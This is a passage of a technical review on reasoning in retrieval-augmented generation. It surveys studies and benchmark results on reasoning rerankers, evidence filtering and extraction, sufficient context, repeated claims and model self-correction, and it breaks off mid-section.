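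In the last fix, one model wrote the trace, and a second model read the question, the passage and the finished trace before giving a score. This usually narrowed the gap, but 0.4 to 7.9 points remained.

To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write its verdict, then its reasoning trace, then the verdict again. They ranked the passages using the probabilities at each verdict. NDCG@10 fell from 72.7 before the trace to 68.2 after it on TREC 2019, from 69.2 to 66.0 on TREC 2020, and from 22.0 to 19.5 on BRIGHT. The written verdicts were identical, so the drop came entirely from changes in the probabilities.

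Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace weakens the ranking signal. Their explanation resembles the argument behind Zhao and colleagues' limit on closed-book thinking: the model's internal state represents relevance in fine gradations, and putting it into words loses some of the detail. They present this as a heuristic, and it can't be a strict limit because the model can still read the passage when it gives the final verdict. A simpler possible explanation is that the model just copies its first verdict with near certainty when it gives the second. Replacing the reasoning between the two verdicts with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from the reasoning itself.

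### When yes or no is enough

Reinforcement learning could fix the classification without fixing the ranking because a classifier only needs to label each passage correctly as relevant or irrelevant. If one relevant passage is excellent and another is barely useful, a trace that ends in "true" earns the same reward for either, so the reward doesn't train the model to score the excellent passage higher.

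Suppose a filter has to find passages that answer "Where was Franz Kafka born?", and two rerankers give these scores:

| Passage | Relevance grade | Direct score | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry that gives his birthplace | 3 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| Biography that mentions it in half a sentence | 2 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| History of his family in Prague that never gives it | 1 | 0.56 | 0.999 |
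| Danube guide | 0 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Essay on *The Trial* | 0 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both rerankers keep the first three passages and discard the other two. If the answering model reads everything the filter keeps, the two filters are equally good. But the scores after reasoning rank these three in reverse order, with differences too small to mean anything. NDCG@10 is 1 for the direct scores and (1 + 2/1.585 + 3/2) / (3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2), or 0.79, for the scores after reasoning. If there is room for only one passage, the direct scorer selects the encyclopedia entry and the reasoning model selects the family history, which doesn't contain the answer.

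Extreme scores also make a filter hard to adjust. An operator who wants fewer weak passages can raise the direct scorer's threshold to 0.6, which removes only the family history. With the scores given after reasoning, any threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 keeps the same three passages. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about classifiers. Reasoning improved average accuracy but was often a poor choice where an application needed strict precision.

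### Reasoning over a whole list

A listwise reranker doesn't depend on the probability of one final word, since its trace can compare passages directly. *Rank-K* (Yang, Yates and colleagues, 2025) reported an early success with a 32B reasoning model, which scored 30.1 when reranking the top 20 documents on BRIGHT. RankZephyr, a listwise reranker that doesn't reason, scored 21.1, but it has only 7 billion parameters and was trained differently.

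ReasonRank provides a better test. Liu, Ma and colleagues built about 13,000 training examples from expert questions, coding, mathematics and web searches, with reasoning traces and rankings from DeepSeek-R1. They trained the model first to imitate these and then by reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined NDCG@10 with the share of relevant passages ranked in the top ten and similarity to R1's ranking. They also trained versions that wrote only the ranking.

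*Think Thrice Before Reranking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MERIT-Rank, a model that ranks the passages three times, by their meaning, the user's intent and the evidence they contain, and then reasons about how to combine the three rankings. All the systems below reranked the same 100 search results for each BRIGHT question.

| System | Reasoning | NDCG@10 on BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
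| Search results before reranking | – | 30.6 |
| RankZephyr, 7B | None | 22.6 |
| Rank1, 32B | Each passage separately | 28.3 |
| Rank-K, 32B | Whole list | 32.6 |
| ReasonRank, 7B | None | 33.6 |
| ReasonRank, 7B | Whole list | 35.7 |
| ReasonRank, 32B | Whole list | 38.0 |
| MERIT-Rank, 7B | None | 32.2 |
| MERIT-Rank, 7B | Whole list, from three perspectives | 37.1 |
| MERIT-Rank, 32B | Whole list, from three perspectives | 39.2 |

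In models with 7 billion parameters, reasoning raised scores by about 2 points in ReasonRank and 5 in MERIT-Rank. Training data had a larger effect than reasoning in ReasonRank, whose score fell by 5.7 points when the researchers trained it only on web searches. A version of ReasonRank without reasoning also beat Rank-K, a much larger model that reasons.

Reasoning helped ReasonRank only after reinforcement learning. After imitation learning alone, the version with reasoning scored 33.2 and the version without scored 33.0. Reinforcement learning then added 2.6 points with reasoning and 0.6 without. ReasonRank's reward depended on the order of the passages, whereas Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts. This difference may be one reason their reasoning models never caught up.

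Listwise reasoning can also be faster than pointwise reasoning. ReasonRank ran 2 to 2.7 times as fast as Rank1 at the same size because it writes one reasoning trace for each window of 20 passages, while Rank1 writes one for every passage.

These gains don't extend to every kind of search. In MERIT-Rank's tests on the 2019 and 2020 TREC sets, RankZephyr averaged 72.3 without reasoning, slightly more than the 71.9 of the much larger 32B ReasonRank. *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helped listwise rerankers fit the kind of data they had trained on but made them less consistent and worse on unfamiliar data. Pointwise scorers that don't reason can also do well on hard searches. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), one such scorer, zerank-2, reached 37.8 on BRIGHT, close to the 32B ReasonRank's score, although the two may have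 started from different search results.

Even when reasoning helps a listwise reranker, longer traces may add nothing. *Stop Overthinking* (Liu and Li, 2026) examined Rank-K on TREC 2020. As its average response grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens, NDCG@10 stayed near 0.642. The model often generated a ranking, questioned it, went over the same sentences again and returned to its original ranking. Of all the rankings in its traces, 21% were repeats that came after the last new ranking.

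Liu and Li then sampled 16 responses to each training query, picked the shortest one that was at least as good as the average, and trained Rank-K on the selected responses. On web and news searches, the trained model generated 34–37% fewer tokens, while average NDCG@10 fell by only 0.002.

The flat curve on TREC 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks, because RankZephyr scored 0.633 there without reasoning, which left little to improve. On three collections of translated news, where RankZephyr scored below 0.3, Rank-K scored about 0.44. Its traces could be about a third shorter there too, but Liu and Li did not test a sixfold range of lengths on those collections or on BRIGHT. The TREC 2020 result still shows that a reranker can use thousands of tokens on easy searches for no benefit.

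### Using the trace without the verdict

A reasoning trace may contain useful information that a written ranking or verdict leaves out. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, tried to recover it from a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier text. One model reads up to 50 passages and writes a trace. A second model reads the passages and the trace, and the system gives each passage a continuous score based on how much attention the words of the trace give to it, without using a verdict.

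With 4B models, measuring attention from the reasoning trace scored 82.2 on average over nine question-answering and memory sets, including the multi-hop HotpotQA. A trained model that used attention from the words of the question instead, with no trace, scored 80.3. The trace also helped before any training, raising the score from 76.1 to 77.5. Part of the gain after training may come from having two trained models instead of one, but the untrained result suggests that the trace itself helps, perhaps by naming a linking fact, such as Prague, that the question leaves out.

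The 32B ReasonRank scored 78.3 on the same sets. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of ranking passages by the model's attention instead of the order it writes out, because the Re3Rank models had trained on questions from two of the nine sources.

In *TFRank*, Fan, Chen and colleagues reduced computation by training a pointwise reranker on reasoning but having it score passages directly when in use.

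### Choosing an evidence filter

A directly trained scorer is the better default for keeping or discarding passages one at a time. Even after reinforcement learning, reasoning roughly matched its verdicts and required generating a trace for every passage. The direct scorer's threshold is also easier to adjust. At a threshold of 0.5, Jedidi and colleagues' direct scorer missed 23% of the relevant passages. A lower threshold would keep some of them but also pass more irrelevant text to the answering model.

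Listwise reasoning makes more sense for multi-hop questions and other searches where one passage explains why another matters. The evidence favours a short reasoning trace, at least to begin with. But a listwise reranker only orders passages, so if the search finds nothing useful, a filter that always keeps the top five will pass on five useless passages. The filter also needs an absolute score, as in Corrective RAG, so that it can discard everything.

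A system could also combine the two methods by scoring every passage directly and reasoning only about the uncertain ones. On TREC 2019, about 11% of the direct scorer's results fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so this would take about 11 reasoning traces per 100 passages. None of these studies tested that design. A better ranking also doesn't guarantee fewer false answers, since the answering model may answer correctly despite a weak passage or misread a good one.

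## Extracting and condensing evidence before the answer

Even a well-chosen passage, such as the Kafka biography, consists mostly of text that the question doesn't need. This extra text can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 64.2% of questions correctly without documents and 53.7% with a full set of relevant and irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 49.3% to 40%. According to the paper, models often gave up a workable line of reasoning from memory and failed to build a reliable one from the documents.

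Thinking for longer doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant documents. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as these documents became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote longer traces and became less accurate. Making the documents longer did not lengthen the traces, so this probably happened because the models treated similar text as useful. A system can shorten the material before the model reasons over it, by dropping passages or reducing them to the few sentences that matter, but this may remove the answer.

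### The reading step in Search-o1

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Search-o1*, gave an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, a separate step for reading documents. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it needs a fact it is unsure of, such as the structure of a chemical, and writes a search query between two special markers.
2. The system detects the closing marker, pauses the model and fetches the top ten web results.
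3. In a separate run, the same model reads these documents together with the query and the trace so far. It writes an analysis, then a short digest of whatever helps with the current step.
4. The system inserts only the digest into the original trace, and the model continues from there.

The model can repeat this several times for one question. Li and colleagues kept whole documents out of the trace because long pages interrupt the reasoning and because they suspected that training focused on reasoning had weakened the model's ability to understand long documents.

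They compared Search-o1 with an agent that also chooses its own searches but has no separate step to condense what it finds. This agent sees ten short snippets, decides which pages to open and reads those in full. Because the two systems also select pages differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the digest. The table averages each system's exact-match scores over two single-hop and four multi-hop question sets.

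| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ without search | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary RAG with Qwen2.5-32B | 49.6 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary RAG with QwQ | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| Search agent with Qwen2.5-32B | 47.7 | 41.9 |
| Search agent with QwQ | 47.8 | 41.8 |
| Search-o1 with QwQ | 48.7 | 44.0 |

Li and colleagues report that Search-o1 beat the QwQ agent by 5.3% on multi-hop questions, a relative gain equal to 2.2 points. Letting the model choose its own searches added much more, about 8 points over ordinary RAG, and it helped Qwen2.5-32B, which has no reasoning training, just as much. On single-hop questions, ordinary RAG with Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better than Search-o1 and needed only one search.

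The multi-hop gain is also uneven. Search-o1 scored 2.2 points higher on HotpotQA, 3.0 on MuSiQue and 4.0 on Bamboogle, but 0.4 lower on 2WikiMultihopQA. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its 4-point gain represents just five more correct answers, yet it accounts for nearly half of the average gain.

None of these figures shows whether false answers became rarer. When a run ended without an answer, Li and colleagues substituted the answer the model had given when reasoning without search, so the system had little chance to abstain.

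### Newer tests of the same step

Both models in that experiment date from late 2024. A more recent system, *MemSearch-o1* (2026), stores fragments of the retrieved documents in a memory that grows as the model searches, then reorganises them around the question. Removing the memory, so that the model read the documents directly, lowered its score from 67.8 to 54.6 on HotpotQA and from 52.0 to 44.3 on MuSiQue. The average drop across eight question sets was 9 points. Removing only the reorganising step lowered scores by about 3 points. These losses are much larger than Search-o1's gain, perhaps because the agent that Search-o1 was compared with could at least choose which pages to open.

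The choice of model to write the digest also matters. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), a study of searches involving images, an agent that summarised web pages itself scored 1.8 to 2.6 points higher than the same kind of agent with a separate summarising model. On the same amount of hardware, it was also 28.5% faster than with a separate summariser of its own size. The agent had practised with its own summaries during training, so an agent without that training might benefit less.

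A summary written for one step can leave out something that a later step needs. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a document that doesn't answer the question can still supply the term needed for the next search. For example, if the question is which river runs through Kafka's birthplace, a page that gives his birthplace as Prague is useful even if it doesn't mention a river. Search-o1 reduces the risk by giving the reading step the whole trace so far, but the trace may not yet indicate what later steps will need.

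Some systems keep more evidence available by choosing what to read before they read it. *SEEDS* (2026) lets a search agent preview evidence before adding it to its trace, which improved results on nine question sets while the agent read much less material in full. In *DocAtlas* (2026), an agent working through a long document can open pages that its search didn't return if they are next to a result or the text refers to them. A general summary is another safeguard against losing evidence. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, a current model, answered questions from paragraphs cut to a quarter of their length. It gave better answers from summaries written without knowing the questions than from randomly selected sentences.

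### Training a model to reason before it extracts

A model can be trained to extract evidence rather than only prompted to write a digest. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, suspected that extractors lose important clues because they start copying before interpreting the passages.

They first tested this on a small scale. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning, extracts and answers for 1,000 Natural Questions, and the researchers kept the roughly 620 examples with correct answers. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to write the reasoning and then the extract, and another to write only the extract. Both extracts had the same maximum length. The table shows how often the text still contained the correct answer, counting only questions where the retrieved passages had contained it.

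| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Extract without reasoning | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Extract after reasoning | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| The reasoning itself | 77.3% | 71.5% |

Reasoning before extracting preserved more answers, especially on HotpotQA, even though the training data contained no HotpotQA questions. Only the reasoning copy kept the answer on 14.5% of the HotpotQA questions, while only the direct copy kept it on 7.3%. The last row shows that the model sometimes found the answer while reasoning but left it out of the extract. Even the better extractor lost a quarter of the available answers on Natural Questions and almost a third on HotpotQA.

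The full system, EviOmni, improves on this with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and an extract, then answers the question three times, using the passages and reasoning, the extract alone, and everything together. Most of the reward depends on how closely these answers match the reference answer, and the rest depends on length and format. When the model answers from the extract alone, the system deletes the passages and reasoning from its input, so the extract has to contain the evidence.

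Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained EviOmni only on Natural Questions. They compared an answering model's exact-match scores when it received EviOmni's extracts and when it received all five passages. The middle column gives the best of five methods that shorten passages without reasoning.

| Question set and model size | All five passages | Best method without reasoning | EviOmni |
|---|---|---|---|
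| Natural Questions, 1.5B | 42.0 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA, 1.5B | 57.0 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| HotpotQA, 1.5B | 19.2 | 18.6 | 20.5 |
| Natural Questions, 7B | 48.8 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| HotpotQA, 7B | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.0 |

The extracts were 16 to 39 times shorter than the passages. Shortening the evidence slightly lowered accuracy on the two mostly single-hop sets but raised it on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose more on two other multi-hop sets that mix the supporting paragraphs with distractors. The 1.5B model's score rose from 32.4 to 38.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 11.8 to 18.0 on MuSiQue.

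EviOmni's lead over the other extractors doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes, because none of them was trained with the same reinforcement learning but without reasoning. The small test with two matched copies is better evidence, and in it the copy that reasoned kept the answer 4 to 7 points more often.

The benefit nearly disappeared in a stronger system that could search again. Zhao, Huang and colleagues put the 7B extractor inside Search-R1, a model trained to run its own searches, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five sets. Average exact match rose from 36.3 to 37.4 with a 7B search model, and from 39.7 to 39.9 with a 32B one, a gain of four questions out of 2,500. The retrieved text was still about nine times shorter, so the extractor's main benefit for the larger model was that it reduced the amount of text to read.

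### Removing whole passages

*NeocorRAG* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves passages intact but removes those that don't connect to the question. The system turns the retrieved text into a graph of simple facts, such as "Kafka – born in – Prague" and "Vltava – flows through – Prague". It starts from the names in the question, follows links from fact to fact, and scores each chain by its similarity to the question. A small language model then chooses among the chains. It can write only chains that exist in the graph, so it can't invent a link.

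The highest-ranked passages always stay. Lower-ranked ones stay only if they contain a fact from a chosen chain. The answering model also receives the chains. On average over four question sets, this filtering cut the number of passages from 5 to 3.5 and irrelevant passages from 2.8 to 1.4. Recall of the supporting passages fell from 84.5% to 80.6%.

Peng and colleagues ran their ablations on HotpotQA with a 3B answering model. They measured F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

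| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 66.8 |
| Model free to write chains that are not in the graph | 58.7 |
| No passage filtering | 57.0 |
| Simpler search for chains | 49.5 |

Filtering added almost 10 points, but with the simpler chain search, the system did worse than it did without filtering. The gains were also smaller with a better answering model. Over all four sets, the best version raised average F1 from 45.7 to 52.6 with the 3B model and from 64.6 to 68.1 with a 70B one. The models that chose the chains did not produce long reasoning traces, so these results support careful selection more than extended thinking.

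Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, also filter without a reasoning trace. They have the answering model draft an answer with no passage, then with each passage separately. At each token of a draft, they measure uncertainty on a scale from 0, when the model is certain of the next token, to 1, when its 128 likeliest choices are equally probable. A passage's value is

gain = average uncertainty without the passage − average uncertainty with it

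and the system drops any passage whose gain is below a threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B and five passages per question, a threshold of 0.05 raised average F1 from 28.8 to 32.2 and cut the input by 76%. Rerankers left F1 at 28.4 to 28.7, but they could only reorder the same five passages. With room for just one passage, the best reranker did help, raising F1 from 22.1 to 27.4, while pruning reached 31.2.

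On 2,724 questions from Natural Questions with five passages each, pruning raised answer F1 from 23.0 to 26.8 even though it lowered NDCG@5, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.082 to 0.046. The token counts imply that the filter kept less than one passage per question on average, and none for about two thirds of the questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model answering from its weights instead of using poor search results. The filter also scores passages by the model's confidence, not by whether its answer is correct, so it can keep a passage that makes the model confident in a wrong answer. Making the threshold stricter eventually lowered F1 again because it excluded passages the model needed.

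### Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

A filter can keep only relevant passages and still leave the question unanswerable. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes relevance from sufficiency, and defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question.

The definition applies to the retrieved text as a whole, and it allows combining facts but not guessing the links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't enough to say where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if the text also names his mother as Alice and states that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. Sufficient context can still be wrong. A page that falsely gives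 Vienna as Kafka's birthplace supports a plausible answer, so it would pass a sufficiency check, and the truth of the answer has to be checked separately.

A system can apply the definition while in use because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Searching the text for the correct answer agreed with the labels on 81%, but that method works only when the correct answer is already known.

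Joren and colleagues then applied this test to standard question sets. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions they sampled had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies the passages. Adding retrieved text raised the overall accuracy of models from 2024, but it also made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the text answers some of the questions, but the models still gave false answers to many questions with insufficient context.

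The models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context, so abstaining on all of them would discard many correct answers. Often the models had learned the answer or a missing link in training, and on yes-or-no questions they could be right by chance. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The benefit was clearest on HotpotQA, and the label added nothing for one model on MuSiQue.

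They also suggest using the label to decide when to search again, but did not test the idea. It would work well with a filter, because if the filter removed the only useful passage, the label could reveal the gap before the model answers.

### How often a filter must keep the right passage

Suppose a search has found the passage that a question needs. Without a filter, the model reads it among the distractions and answers correctly 75% of the time. With a filter, it answers correctly 80% of the time if the passage survives and never if the filter drops it. If the filter keeps the passage with probability k, overall accuracy is 0.80k. The filter helps only if

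0.80k > 0.75, so k > 0.9375

A filter that drops the needed passage more than one time in sixteen therefore does more harm than good, even though it makes reading easier.

The assumption that the answer is otherwise lost is often too strict, as Joren and colleagues' 35–62% shows. If the model has a chance c of answering correctly without the passage, the break-even becomes

k = (0.75 − c) / (0.80 − c)

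With c at 35%, the break-even point falls to 88.9%. False answers have a separate break-even point, which depends on whether the model guesses or abstains when the passage is missing. The table assumes that the model never abstains when it has the passage, so filtering lowers its error rate in those cases from 25% to 20%.

| Without the passage, the model is | Keep rate needed for accuracy | Keep rate needed for false answers |
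|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| Right 35% of the time, otherwise wrong | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Wrong half the time, otherwise abstains | 93.75% | 83.3% |
| Always abstaining | 93.75% | Any |

Filtering is therefore safer with a cautious answering model. At a keep rate of 85%, the model in the third row would answer fewer questions correctly (68%, down from 75%) but give very slightly fewer false answers.

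Multi-hop questions require the filter to keep each needed passage more reliably. If a question needs two passages and the filter judges them independently, it must keep each one 96.8% of the time to keep both 93.75% of the time. With four passages, it must keep each one 98.4% of the time. The required rate is also higher when the answering model is better. If filtering improves reading accuracy from 90% to 92%, the filter has to keep the needed passage 97.8% of the time.

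NeocorRAG retained about 98% of the original recall on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, 96% on MuSiQue and 88% on Natural Questions. These percentages only approximate k because they measure supporting passages rather than questions. The Natural Questions figure is below the break-even in the first example, but the 3B model's F1 on that dataset still rose from 49.9 to 57.2 because cleaner evidence helped it by far more than five points. The 70B model gained only 2.3 points.

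The small extractor that reasoned before copying kept 75% of the answers on Natural Questions. If the other 25% were lost, reading accuracy on the remaining questions would have to rise by a third, for example from 60% to 80%, to keep overall accuracy the same. This may be why shortening the evidence helped more often on multi-hop questions, where there is more irrelevant text to remove, than on simple ones.

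### Repeated claims

A model's answer depends on how often the same claim appears in the passages it is given, as well as on what each passage contains. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collects 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web paragraphs for each, some supporting "yes" and others "no".

In one experiment, Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The documents were either different pieces of evidence or reworded versions of a single piece. Different pieces should count for more, since rewording adds no new evidence. But the models changed their answers more often when they saw the reworded versions.

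| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When there were only one or two documents, different evidence persuaded Llama more than the repeated argument did, but the repeated argument became more persuasive as the number of documents grew. Repetition might not explain the whole difference, because a language model wrote the rewordings and may have made the argument clearer than the original web text.

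Explicit reasoning did not appear to correct how the models weighed the evidence. When Naphade asked them to reason step by step, the average probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point. However, the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had answered, and the test was not limited to the repeated documents. Shifts in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average, although a plot of individual answers also shows little change. Still, DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained to reason, was the model most often swayed by repeated arguments.

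The models were also bad at identifying which documents had influenced their answers. Naphade prompted Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. A filter therefore shouldn't rely on the answering model's account of which evidence mattered.

Showing the models one document from each side first made them harder to sway and weakened the effect of repetition, though some smaller models still favoured the reworded documents. Naphade recommends removing duplicates, shuffling the order of the documents and searching for opposing views. A condensing step could remove duplicates by merging pages that repeat one source, as long as the digest doesn't present them as several sources in agreement.

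## Self-reflection without new evidence

A system can ask the model to review its own answer before searching again. Reasoning models often do this unprompted in their traces. Self-reflection can't supply an arbitrary fact that is missing from the weights, but it can recover a stored fact that the first attempt missed or lead the model to abstain. It can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

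### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its work by answering its own questions. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, the model:

1. drafts a list, which might include Hillary Clinton;
2. writes checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?";
3. answers each question (in this case, Chicago);
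4. writes a final list that takes these answers into account.

The better versions leave the draft out of the prompt during the third step, because a model tends to repeat its own false claim when the prompt includes it. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions.

The tests used Llama 65B, which has no reasoning training. When the model listed people by profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. It had evidently stored many facts that it did not use while drafting.

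On these lists, the best version cut wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4% while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, which means roughly half as many unsupported facts and slightly fewer supported ones. The method therefore worked mainly by deleting claims, although it also found more correct answers on closed-book questions with several answers.

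*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) later found a smaller benefit from hiding the draft. The model caught 59% of errors with separate checking questions and 55% when it reviewed its whole response, and the separate questions did not increase false alarms.

### Reviews that lowered accuracy

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler form of self-review, asking a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and answer again.

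| Accuracy | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, closed-book HotpotQA | 49% | 49% | 43% |

The wording of the prompt probably contributed as much to the collapse on CommonSenseQA as the model's judgement did. The wrong options often look plausible, and asking a model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them. Wording clearly mattered for Llama 2, whose mathematics score fell from 62% to 43.5% when it was asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

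Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the known correct answer to decide when to stop. This rule protects every right answer from revision, which a model reviewing its own work can't reliably do. GPT-4 reached 59% on HotpotQA with the rule but fell to 43% without it, though both figures are rough because the set had only 100 questions.

*MatSciBench* (2025) found the same weakness in materials science. Across five models answering without thinking, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a fault that didn't exist.

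### Corrected answers minus spoiled answers

The net gain from a review is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a review then changes 24 answers. Nine go from wrong to right, nine from right to wrong, and six from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy is still 60%, even though the review used extra computation on every question.

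In this example, the review corrects 22.5% of the wrong answers and spoils 15% of the right ones. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers corrected and *s* the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − as

This is positive only if a is below f/(f + s), which is 60% here. At the same rates, a model that started at 30% would gain about 11 points, and one at 80% would lose 7.5. A review that raises accuracy on hard questions can therefore lower it on easy ones. In *MatSciBench*, self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

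d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found a real case close to the 60% example. They told a small Qwen2.5 model to reconsider its answers to cryptic crossword clues. Out of 83,200 answers, this corrected 5,380 and spoiled 5,004, so accuracy rose by less than half a point. The same prompt raised its mathematics score from 32.2% to 40.6%.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of change in newer models. The table gives some results as percentages of all questions. SAT problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH contains hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert questions.

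| Model and task | Right before | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |

SAT solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and models changed very few correct ones to wrong ones on review. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because so few of its answers were correct to begin with. If it corrected and introduced errors at the same rates elsewhere, it would lose accuracy on any set where it started above about 22%.

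The Gemini Pro models gained only about one point on each of the BBEH and HLE sets. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, which leaves less for a separate review to fix.

### Reflection inside the reasoning trace

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how eight reasoning models reflect on their answers to five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every possible answer in each reasoning trace, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

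The text that models generated after their first answer used 17–48% of the tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On average, all eight models changed more wrong answers to right than right answers to wrong, though not on every problem set. One small model's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on the AMC competition problems.

These gains look small partly because most first answers were already right. Qwen3-8B improved from 81.2% to 84.7%, which removed almost a fifth of its errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens but scored only 80.9%. Most reflections didn't change the answer, but the few that did raised accuracy overall.

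The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported the same pattern and found that 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier work. The paper's proposed system, which interrupts a recheck if similar ones have rarely found errors, saved up to 20.3% of tokens at about the same accuracy.

Reasoning training seems to improve a model's first answer more than its ability to correct that answer. In the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

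A dramatic change of direction in a reasoning trace often signals a wrong answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found such changes in about 6% of more than a million traces. On mathematics problems, the small Qwen model answered correctly in 14% of traces with a change of strategy and 33% of those without. Much of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on harder problems, but about 8 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for the problem.

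### Recovery from inserted errors

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested self-correction by tampering with traces. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine of their models had solved, cut each model's trace at one of five points and changed the text there. Some changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical "fact", while others inserted irrelevant text. Each model then continued its own trace eight times, and recovery meant reaching the right answer at least five times.

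Most models recovered almost every time. In one comparison, when the changes came 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered 99% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter model 94%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 65%. The strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps with reasoning in between.

Recovery made the traces longer. The table shows the average increase in length, not counting the inserted text.

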